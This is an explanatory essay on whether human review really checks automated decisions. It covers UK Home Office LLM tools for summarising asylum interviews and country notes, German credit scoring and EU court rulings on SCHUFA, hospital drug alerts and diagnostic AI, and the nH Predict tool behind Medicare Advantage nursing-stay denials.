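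In November 2024 the Guardian reported on training manuals that another campaign group, Privacy International, had obtained. According to the manuals, an official who rejects a recommendation must write an explanation and tick boxes giving the reasons, while an official who accepts one clicks one button and confirms that other Home Office records are up to date. The Home Office replied that a person looks at every recommendation.

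Polish job centres had the same imbalance, and clerks there rarely overrode the program, but that doesn't prove Home Office officials do the same. The rate at which those officials reject IPIC's recommendations would help to show whether the recommendations are binding in practice, but none of these disclosures includes it.

### One asylum claim, from interview to decision

The Home Office's two newest asylum tools use a large language model, the kind of text-generating AI behind chatbots, to summarise material for caseworkers. Asylum Policy Search (APS) answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in a claimant's country by finding and summarising official notes. All asylum decision-makers have had it since July 2025. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), which went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview. Open Rights Group's *The Use of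 ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The error rates below are therefore weak evidence of how a newer model would perform.

Samira, an invented claimant, tells her interviewer that police detained her twice for political work. Near the end of the interview, she mentions that officers came to her mother's house after she fled. This detail matters most because it suggests that the police still want her.

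The interview transcript can exceed 50 pages, and Samira may correct it. ACS then produces a summary of it. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that she may not see this summary. If it covered both detentions but left out the visit to her mother, nothing in it would look wrong.

Next the caseworker asks APS whether former detainees face danger on return. The answer summarises country notes that are already digests of other reports, which Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) calls a summary of summaries. Perhaps the full note states that people still wanted by the police are at much greater risk, and the answer leaves this out. This second omission is more likely because a caseworker who has not noticed the visit has no reason to ask about such people.

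The caseworker must still read all the evidence before deciding. The faulty summary does no harm if they read the transcript closely and find the visit, but if they skim it, they may refuse the claim on the grounds that the police have no continuing interest in Samira. She'll see that the refusal letter doesn't mention the visit, but she doesn't know that a summary exists and can't tell whether the caseworker disbelieved her or never noticed what she said.

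| Stage | How the visit could drop out | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | The interpreter mistranslates it, or the interviewer moves on | Samira, if she follows what is happening |
| Transcript | The record of her answer is wrong | Samira, who can correct it |
| ACS summary | The model leaves it out | A caseworker who reads the transcript closely, or a specialist if this summary is among the few sampled |
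| APS search | The answer omits the passage that makes the visit important | A caseworker who opens the full country note |
| Decision | The caseworker relies on the summary | A quality checker, if this case is sampled |
| Refusal letter | The letter does not mention the visit | Samira or her lawyer, without knowing the cause |

A fabrication is easier to catch than an omission because there is a specific claim to check. In July 2026 a judge in the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, examined a refusal that cited a Home Office policy note on Morocco. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* reports the judge's finding that no such note appeared ever to have existed. The judge thought the references bore the hallmarks of AI and said that, if so, this was "an extremely serious failing". This does not establish that APS produced the references, but no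 one at the Home Office can have opened the note before sending the refusal. The main safeguard in the design of APS is that staff open the full note.

### What the pilot could show

The Home Office tested both tools between May and December 2024, according to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Each trial compared caseworkers who had the tool with others who did not, in two offices chosen because they were available. The evaluation does not report random assignment, and caseworkers logged their own times.

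| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

ACS cut the time spent reviewing a transcript by 32%, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. With APS, caseworkers saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

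In the pilot, technical specialists read every ACS summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The evaluation found that decision quality was similar with and without the tool, but caseworkers never received the summaries that the specialists had removed. The result therefore applies to ACS with a specialist checking every summary, an arrangement the Home Office did not keep when it introduced the tool nationally.

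The quality comparison was also so small that it could have missed a fairly large decline. Checkers reviewed only a sample of decisions, and the evaluation doesn't give its size. Even if they had reviewed all 429 logged ACS cases and about half had met the standard, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points. The pilot could not test whether errors fell more heavily on particular groups. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly, but the numbers were too small to test all characteristics.

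The surveys of users' confidence were small. Of the 26 ACS users who responded, about six (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. Of the 39 APS respondents, 79% were confident that its answers represented the country notes accurately, and about two (5%) were not. None of the ACS users interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is weak evidence against automation bias because users don't know when they have missed something that a summary left out.

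Some users saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple. With references, a caseworker could check the facts in the summary within seconds. References would help Samira less, because they would not point the caseworker to a fact the summary had left out.

Outsiders cannot examine the underlying evidence. The ICO's June ruling, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), allowed the Home Office to withhold further material about the evaluation on the grounds that it concerned policy still being formed and information given in confidence.

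### What checks found after the national launch

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 ACS summaries. According to Illingworth, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed; the results of the other 19 are unexplained. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or that someone had flagged. Of these, 30 failed again (15% of the original 203).

Open Rights Group estimated that 0.3% of summaries were checked. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* shows that this figure is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases over the four months. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries ACS produced. If only a third of those cases had a summary, the share checked would be about 0.9%.

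If specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the true rate of first-stage failure probably lies between 16% and 28%, however many summaries ACS produced, but it is unclear how they chose them. Because they checked so small a share, more than 99% of summaries probably reached a caseworker without a specialist's check, whereas none did in the pilot. If the sample is typical, between 150 and 220 of every 1,000 summaries were unfit for use, depending on which review one counts.

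Both rates exceed the pilot's 9%, though the tests differed. Specialists now fail a summary if they judge it not useful for getting an overview of the case, or if they score it 2 or below for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score can't make a summary fail. A specialist might still fail Samira's summary as not useful because it omits the police visit, but could also pass it as a consistent and helpful account of everything else. Missing information was one reason for removing summaries in the pilot, so the later test looks more lenient on omissions, yet a higher share of summaries failed it.

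Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If even 15% of summaries were faulty, caseworkers must have received thousands of faulty ones. Some probably noticed a fault and went back to the transcript without reporting it, and others may not have noticed. The number of reports doesn't show how often each happened, so it isn't evidence that human review works.

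APS is now checked less than ACS. The Home Office had earlier told Parliament, in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, that experts would keep testing APS after its introduction and that the department logged every question for possible audit. Electronic Immigration Network reports that by August 2026 the minister Anna Turley had confirmed that the testing had ended. The logs would still allow a later audit, but the Home Office has no plans for an independent one.

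### The argument over the time saved

The Home Office argues that caseworkers face long transcripts and a heavy mental load, and that the tools help them navigate a case without deciding it. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, states that caseworkers must read all the evidence, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document. People also miss things when they read 50 pages without software. Nobody has published how often unaided caseworkers do so, and without that figure, a 15% or 22% failure rate for summaries can't show that decisions got worse. Faster decisions would also help claimants, many of whom wait a long time.

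Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved had been spent reviewing the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. This is slightly overstated, because a caseworker who knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, and pilot users described the summary as a refresher. But a third less time is a large saving for someone who still reads every page with the same care. The Home Office could test whether caseworkers still read closely by planting an important fact late in practice transcripts, leaving it out of the summaries, and counting how many caseworkers find it.

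Working conditions make careless reading more likely. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the chief inspector's report on the second half of 2025, found that managers had put productivity ahead of quality. For over two years, interviews and decisions had missed the target of 75% in the top two quality grades. *Regular procedure*, from the AIDA database on European asylum systems, records that only 52% of decisions met the Home Office's standards in 2024. The inspector also criticised rushed recruitment and shortened training. New caseworkers take the longest to find country information, so they have the most to gain from APS, but they are also the least likely to notice what an answer lacks.

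These problems predate the national launch of ACS, so the tool did not cause them, but they make it less certain that a caseworker will catch its mistakes. Under the standard for meaningful human involvement, caseworkers have the authority and information to disregard a summary. It is doubtful that they have the time, because the tool is used to save time.

The promised efficiency has not yet appeared in the overall figures. Open Rights Group calculated that the average number of monthly decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Many things besides ACS affect these figures, so they don't show that the tool slowed decisions. But ministers can't yet cite faster decisions across the system as compensation for the errors.

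Secrecy is the other main objection. Turley wrote in August that claimants "are not specifically told" that AI has played a part in considering their claim. The Home Office has also withheld the model's instructions and redacted the data protection assessments it released. It has not listed either tool in the government's public register of algorithms. It says that development began before registration became compulsory and that it is now completing the records. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) concludes that the Home Office's approach is probably unlawful, partly because claimants may be unable to correct a faulty summary of their data. The group commissioned the opinion, which is not a court ruling.

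Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools and commission an independent audit. Based on the pilot, a narrower remedy for ACS would be to restore the specialist check of every summary, though that would use up some of the time saved. Showing claimants the summary would take less time, and they are the people best placed to spot an omission. Samira, for example, would notice at once that the visit to her mother was missing.

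### What an appeal can repair

Most people who are refused asylum can appeal to an independent tribunal under the Nationality, Immigration and Asylum Act 2002. The judge hears the claimant and considers the evidence afresh, so Samira could describe the police visit again. A refusal is therefore formally reversible, and reversal on appeal is common. Tribunals allowed close to half of the asylum appeals they decided in 2023 and 2024, according to Home Office statistics. That share isn't the error rate for all refusals, because people with hopeless cases may not appeal and judges often see evidence that the caseworker did not have.

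An appeal made from inside the country suspends the claimant's removal. But if the Home Office certifies a claim as clearly unfounded, the claimant has no right of appeal and must apply for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful. Claimants who miss the appeal deadline or can't find a lawyer may also lose their protection from removal. Amnesty UK has warned that the Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny of Home Office decisions, according to an Electronic Immigration Network headline from October 2026.

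A successful appeal cannot restore the time a claimant spent waiting. Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results* reports that appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, and the inspector notes that the backlog has since grown. During the wait, most claimants are not allowed to work, and those with family abroad may have to wait to bring them to safety. The Home Office can also detain people it intends to remove, and UK law sets no general time limit on immigration detention. A judge can order a detainee's release and sometimes compensation.

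Successful appeals could reveal which summaries had misled a caseworker. Tuckett found that the Home Office learned little from these appeals and recommended a system for passing the results back to those who make the first decisions. For ACS, this would mean comparing the summary with the transcript whenever a judge relied on a fact that the refusal had ignored. Without that check, the department could lose Samira's appeal and never find out that the summary had misled the caseworker.

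Removal to danger is different because no British court controls the people who inflict the harm. If the Home Office removes Samira and then discovers the police visit in her transcript, it can cancel the refusal and offer her a visa, but she can use it only if she is alive, free and able to leave. If the police have already tortured her, the new decision cannot undo it. She may also be unable to report the mistake, so the most harmful errors are among the least likely to come to light. A mistaken grant of asylum is less final, since the Home Office can usually revisit it while the person is still in the country.

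## Credit scores and loan refusals

Someone refused a loan can usually try another lender, whereas asylum seekers in the UK can apply only to the Home Office. This makes a lending mistake easier to repair, unless the next lender relies on the same faulty information. That often happens because lenders buy credit scores from the same few companies. A credit score is a numerical estimate of how likely a person is to meet future payments, based on how people with similar records have behaved. In Germany the usual supplier is SCHUFA, a private credit bureau.

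### From application to answer

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) traces how German banks handle consumer loans of up to about €1 million. Suppose Paula wants €10,000 for a used car. She fills in a form about her finances, online or with an adviser at a branch. The bank's software combines her answers and account history with her SCHUFA score, which draws on details such as missed payments, credit cards and current loans. The software then applies rules chosen by the bank's management and shows a colour. The bankers interviewed said these are fixed if-then rules and involve no machine learning.

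Green means the adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the software gave no clear result, so the adviser passes the application to a risk analyst, who examines it individually and can largely disregard the software.

Staff can change the result at several points. An adviser can correct a mistake on the form or take an unusual application out of the system. One banker recalled parents on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a home loan until a colleague suggested processing the application by hand. Another described a man whose severance payment easily covered the ten months until his pension began, but the software would have treated him as having no income. Online applicants are less likely to get this help, and one banker complained that online forms leave no space to explain unusual circumstances.

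A red result on an ordinary-looking application is the hardest to change. Züger and colleagues report that advisers, and especially analysts, may override the software. But HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary of the same research, states that advisers have no authority to decide when the data are clear, except for special solutions in individual cases. If so, Paula's adviser could help only by arguing that she is a special case.

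Discretion can also hurt applicants. One adviser described colleagues who turned down a business customer with sound figures because they had once seen a default in the same industry.

### What gives lending staff real influence

Researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin conducted the study. They held a roundtable with 13 experts, then 13 interviews with 19 people. Ten of the interviewees worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and staff of SCHUFA and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. The researchers coded the transcripts and used them to map everyone and everything that contributes to a loan decision.

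Legal scholars had listed nine roles that people play in automated systems. In lending, advisers mainly had the "interface" role, helping customers use the system properly. Analysts had the "resilience" role, which originally meant taking over when a system fails. Züger and colleagues extend it to cases that the software passes to a person because the result is uncertain, as with a yellow result. They also propose a new role for staff who notice that a case lies outside the system's rules and handle it differently. Software can trigger an analyst's review automatically, but the parents on leave depended on an employee noticing that the rules did not fit them.

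The researchers found fourteen human and technological factors that affect these decisions, as well as outside pressures such as staff shortages. An analyst who assesses an applicant's finances from scratch has more influence than one who works from the software's recommendation. Bonuses for accurate forecasts may make staff cautious, while bonuses for lending volume may make them approve more loans. Staff who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may prefer to follow the software, as clerks in Polish job centres did.

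Many employees did not understand the system well enough to judge its advice. Some who used it every day called it AI, while managers explained that it only applied rules. An employee who believes it has learned from thousands of past loans may defer to a cut-off that a manager chose. HIIG warns that poor understanding can also make staff question the system too much.

The study also examines whether banks record and learn from wrong decisions. Banks can do this more easily for approvals, because they see when borrowers stop paying. If a bank refuses someone who would have repaid, it usually never finds out. An adviser who keeps accepting wrong red results therefore gets no feedback.

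These findings come largely from professionals describing their own field, and the interviewees included no loan applicants. One risk expert insisted that people make the final decision. The study does not measure how often staff override a red or green result, or whether they are right when they do.

### When a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) described lending differently in a case brought by a woman known as OQ. A lender had refused her a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information. She asked SCHUFA to give her her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to lend. OQ complained to the regional data protection authority in 2018 and lost. She then went to court in Wiesbaden,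 and the court referred the case to the CJEU.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This wording is still in force, and member states' first compromise draft of a wider reform dropped a proposal to weaken it, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the digital rights network EDRi.

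In CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA ruling, the Court took the article's three conditions in turn:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but its preamble includes measures that significantly affect a person. The Court held that this is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score.
- **The decision must be solely automated.** SCHUFA's software calculated the score from personal data, so this condition was met.
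- **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. A number on which the lender "draws strongly" therefore affects the applicant significantly.

The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could treat its score as mere preparation and escape Article 22, even though the score largely determined the result. OQ would also be unable to get an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to provide one because it had made no automated decision, and the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

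Such a score is therefore prohibited, even if nobody objects, unless one of the three exceptions applies. Under the ruling, advice that lenders almost always follow is itself a decision, which gives legal force to the idea of a de facto binding output.

The Court attributed the automated decision to SCHUFA, and the bank's behaviour mattered only as evidence of how strongly the score affected the applicant. Züger and colleagues are therefore not quite right to read the ruling as making a bank's decision solely automated whenever an employee relies strongly on the score. Under the Court's approach, the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as a cut-off and ordinary information when another gives it little weight. SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses the score, and an applicant is even less likely to know.

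Whether the bank's own refusal also falls under Article 22 depends on how much say its staff have in the decision. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) collects relevant decisions by national regulators. Spain's regulator found in 2021 that Caixabank's use of customer profiles fell outside the article because employees exercised independent judgement on loans and prices. It still fined the bank €6 million, partly for telling customers too little about the profiles. Finland's regulator applied the article to the lender Svea Ekonomi, which automatically excluded applicants by age, so even a simple rule can fall under it. Article 22 would probably also cover a red result that Paula's adviser has no authority to change, but not an analyst's fresh decision on a yellow case.

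### The right to an explanation

The SCHUFA ruling left open how much a bureau must reveal, although Mike credits it with rejecting the trade-secret defence. The Court addressed that question in February 2025, in case C-203/22, which CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information the bureau then gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

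An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the customer needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores for comparison. The Court of Justice held instead that handing over an algorithm explains too little to a layperson. The bureau must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It might, for example, tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

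A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. National law may not exempt all trade secrets from disclosure.

German courts were slow to put these judgments into practice. *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (Janal, 2026) criticises this in its title, which turns EU law's principle of effectiveness into a "principle of ineffectiveness". Three weeks after that article, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four cases about SCHUFA scores and sent the cases back to Dresden for rehearing (*Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, ntv, 2026). SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). The judges also named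 six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

Press coverage was divided over who had won. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, describes the decision as favouring the data collectors, because people have a right to the fuller explanation only if a company based its contract decision substantially on the score. This condition follows from the reasoning of the 2023 ruling, but it may mean that someone who wants to check their score before applying for a mortgage has no right to that explanation. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), warns against dismissing the October rulings as outdated just because SCHUFA is replacing its old scoring model.

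Applicants could also learn more before they apply. In 2022 Sweden's regulator fined the bank Klarna, in part because its privacy notice listed the types of data the bank used but not the circumstances that always led to a refusal. Mike treats disclosing those circumstances as a standard for credit scoring generally, which would let Paula find out before applying if she was certain to be refused.

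### What a refused applicant can do

| Option | When it helps | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse an offer | The lender offers a loan on poor terms | A better offer, or the means to manage without the loan |
| Apply elsewhere | Other lenders use different data or cut-offs | Time, and sometimes a slightly lower score |
| Correct the data | The record is wrong | Evidence, and a wait for the bureau and lender to update |
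| Demand human review | The record is right but leaves out something important | A reviewer with authority to depart from the score |
| Change what the score measures | The record is right and the lender will not make an exception | Money or time, and knowledge of how the score works |

If a bank offers Paula a loan at a high rate, she can turn it down at once and owe nothing, much as she could turn down a recommendation. If the bank refuses her a loan, she has nothing to turn down, and all her remaining options take effort.

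Credit records contain errors often enough to be worth checking. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported on 1,001 consumers who had checked their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found at least one potentially important error, and 21% got a report changed after disputing it. Corrections changed the scores of 13%, and for about 5% the change was large enough that they might have paid less for a car loan. Most corrections therefore did not move people into a better price band, though the figures are old and cover only the US. Credit bureaus must also eventually delete some accurate records. On the day of the SCHUFA ruling, the Court found that bureaus were keeping information about people's release from their debts for too long (CJEU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023).

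Human review is harder to use because two organisations share the decision. A reviewer at SCHUFA can check the data and the calculation, but only the bank can grant the loan, and its reviewer can't recalculate the score. The bank's reviewer is therefore more useful to someone like the man with the severance payment, whose record was accurate but misleading.

EU member states have had to apply a revised consumer credit directive since 20 November 2026. Under it, an applicant can ask the lender for an explanation and a human review whenever the assessment involves automated processing, even if an employee made the final decision. This rule avoids much of the argument over whether a decision was "solely" automated. The directive does not cover mortgages, and it is too recent for anyone to know how often reviewers will change a result.

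### Algorithmic recourse with a small score

Paula is using algorithmic recourse if she changes the facts about herself that the score measures. Suppose her bank's score starts at 40 points. It adds one point for every €50 of monthly income and five points for every year since she opened her oldest account, and subtracts six points for every credit card. A score of 90 or more is green, 80 to 89 is yellow, and anything lower is red.

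Paula earns €2,400 a month, opened her oldest account three years ago and has four credit cards. Her score is 40 + 48 + 15 − 24 = 79, one point too low for an analyst to see her application. She needs 11 more points for a green result.

| Change | New score | Could Paula do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Close two credit cards | 91 (green) | Yes, probably within weeks |
| Have opened her oldest account three years earlier | 94 (green) | No |
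| Earn €550 more a month | 90 (green) | Only with a pay rise of about 23% |

Researchers treat recourse as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be Paula's current details, *x′* her changed details, *s* the score, and *c* the burden on her of making the change. They minimise *c*(*x*, *x′*), provided that *s*(*x′*) is at least 90 and that *x′* is among the changes she can actually make. Closing two cards satisfies both conditions, while an older account satisfies only the first. An explanation that mentioned only the account's age might help Paula understand and contest the refusal, the purpose the Court had in mind in C-203/22, but it would not help her get a loan.

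If one of the four cards belongs to someone else, correcting the record raises her score to 85, which sends her application to an analyst but does not by itself get her the loan.

Advice on recourse can go out of date. If Paula closes two cards and the bank meanwhile raises the green cut-off to 95, her 91 points are no longer enough. A new scoring model could have the same effect by giving cards less weight. Banks have some reason to make such changes, because closing an unused card improves Paula's score without making her more likely to repay. A score that people can raise this way becomes a worse guide to risk. A lender that wants to offer useful recourse should therefore base its score on things that people can change and that affect whether they repay, such as the size of their debts.

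### Refusal notices in the United States

US law gives applicants who are refused credit a right to an explanation, whether or not the decision was automated. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The lender can't simply state that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

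Official guidance on the rules, however, lets a lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A lender could list "number of credit cards" in its notice to Paula without telling her that she had too many, or that closing two would be enough.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the refusal relied on a credit report. The lender must name the bureau, disclose any score it used and the main factors behind it, and tell the applicant about their right to a free report and to dispute errors. The bureau must usually investigate a dispute within 30 days. The lender must also tell the applicant that the bureau did not make the decision and can't give the reasons for it. SCHUFA took essentially the same position in OQ's case, but US applicants need the bureau's explanation less because the lender must give them one.

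A lender can also respond with a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan. An applicant who accepts it does not count as refused under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the lender need not give reasons for turning down the original request. Someone who badly needs money may therefore accept worse terms and never learn that the lender acted on a mistake. Separate pricing rules often require a notice when a credit report led to worse terms, but that notice need not explain the decision as a refusal notice must.

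### What a second loan cannot replace

The wrong refusal does Paula little harm if another bank lends her €10,000 the following week on the same terms, but she loses money if the second loan has a higher interest rate. Over five years, €10,000 costs about €1,600 in interest at 6% a year and about €2,750 at 10%. Correcting her score later would not oblige the second bank to refund the difference of roughly €1,150. She could refinance if she learned of the error and a cheaper lender accepted her.

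When lenders use the same credit score, an applicant refused by one has more trouble getting a loan from another. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse one creditworthy applicant in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all follow the same score, they refuse 100 in 1,000. German banks fall between these cases because they also use their own account data. But a bank has no such data on new customers, so it may rely more heavily on the shared score when someone applies after being refused elsewhere.

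Courts rarely rule in time to help an applicant get a particular loan. OQ complained in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023. By then SCHUFA said it had deleted the disputed score. The Austrian phone customer won in a national court in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce that judgment in 2025.

The deadline for buying a home can pass before a credit record is corrected. The GDPR generally gives a company one month to respond to a request for correction, and up to two more if the request is complex. If a seller gives Paula four weeks to arrange a mortgage and SCHUFA corrects her record in the sixth week, the bank may then be willing to lend her the money, but the seller may already have sold the flat to someone else.

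## Medical advice and insurance denials

A health insurer, like a lender, can refuse money that someone needs by a certain date, and the patient can then only appeal. Hospital software that checks prescriptions or suggests diagnoses gives advice that the doctor can ignore. In both cases the main safeguard is a clinician who reviews the software's output before it affects the patient, but hospital doctors and insurers' reviewers work under very different pressures.

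### Drug alerts and the doctors who override them

When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's computer system checks it against the patient's record and against lists of allergies, maximum doses and dangerous combinations. If the system finds a conflict, it shows an alert. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a menu.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. The share of overrides that experts later judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

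Doctors are right to override many alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined a Korean emergency department where 374,133 medication orders produced 39,286 alerts in under a year. The researchers picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, then checked 382 of those alerts against patients' records. Only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers chose these drugs because they expected the alerts to be poor, so the share of relevant alerts among all alerts is probably higher.

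Suppose a system produces 1,000 alerts and 73 of them matter. A doctor who heeds those 73 and dismisses the rest has an override rate of 92.7%. A doctor who dismisses 92.7% of alerts without reading them has the same rate but misses about 68 of the 73. The system is poor in both cases because it interrupts the doctor 927 times unnecessarily to give 73 useful warnings. If 700 of the alerts mattered instead, the same override rate would mean that the doctor had ignored at least 627 good warnings. Judging either the doctor or the system therefore requires knowing which alerts the doctor dismissed.

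*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and miss the true ones. It also cites research in which alerts and similar tools cut hospital medication errors by as much as 81%, so turning off all the alerts would be a mistake. The paper instead identifies allergy alerts that the patient's own record contradicts by showing that the patient has since taken the drug without harm.

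Patients can refuse a drug, but they rarely learn that it triggered an alert. If the doctor wrongly overrides an allergy alert, a pharmacist or nurse may still catch the mistake. If neither does, the patient may have a reaction that correcting the prescription can't undo.

### When doctors accept wrong diagnoses and ignore right ones

Drug alerts warn doctors about prescriptions they have already chosen, while diagnostic software can supply the diagnosis. Doctors can then err by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice.

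In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the clearest estimate of how often people accept wrong AI suggestions comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

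That comparison does not show how well the radiologists would have done without a suggestion, so part of the drop may come from losing helpful advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include this baseline. Correct advice made participants much more likely to decide correctly, and wrong advice made them less accurate than people working alone.

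Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected a good answer, and others may never have seen one because they wrote their own questions to the model. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the gap may be larger today.

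More recent trials have looked at how to present the advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a trial that randomly assigned physicians reading radiology cases to get either no help or one of three kinds of model output. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning, which they could check, were about 12% more accurate than those without help and also more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. But the studies cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* found that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

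The timing of advice may matter too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study from 2026, tested a voice-based assistant that suggested diagnoses while doctors were still questioning simulated patients, and found a sign of over-reliance. One plausible reason is that a doctor who sees a diagnosis early may stop asking the questions that would rule it out.

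A 2026 trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, was more reassuring. Some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. When the researchers tried to identify these patients from the doctors' notes, they did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. It doesn't show how they handled the chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers compared the notes as a whole and didn't track individual errors.

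### nH Predict and the length of a nursing stay

A doctor who spots a wrong suggestion can leave it out of the treatment plan, but a patient whose insurer refuses to pay has to persuade the insurer to reverse its decision.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These plans require prior authorization for many services, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives care. If the insurer refuses, patients who can't afford the care themselves usually go without it.

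After a stroke or a fracture, an older patient may need weeks of nursing and therapy in a skilled nursing facility. nH Predict estimates how many days the patient will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) explains that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed the program, which compares a new patient with a database of about six million others. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices. The prediction is based on what happened to similar people, which may differ from when this patient can safely go home. If insurers ended some of those earlier stays too soon, the prediction may also be too short.

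The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the insurer let an algorithm's predictions replace the judgement of patients' doctors. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

Potter also cites internal naviHealth documents under which staff in 2023 had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days or risk discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers applied this target to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree with the prediction. If they applied it to an average, an employee who allowed one patient five extra days had to cut five days from others.

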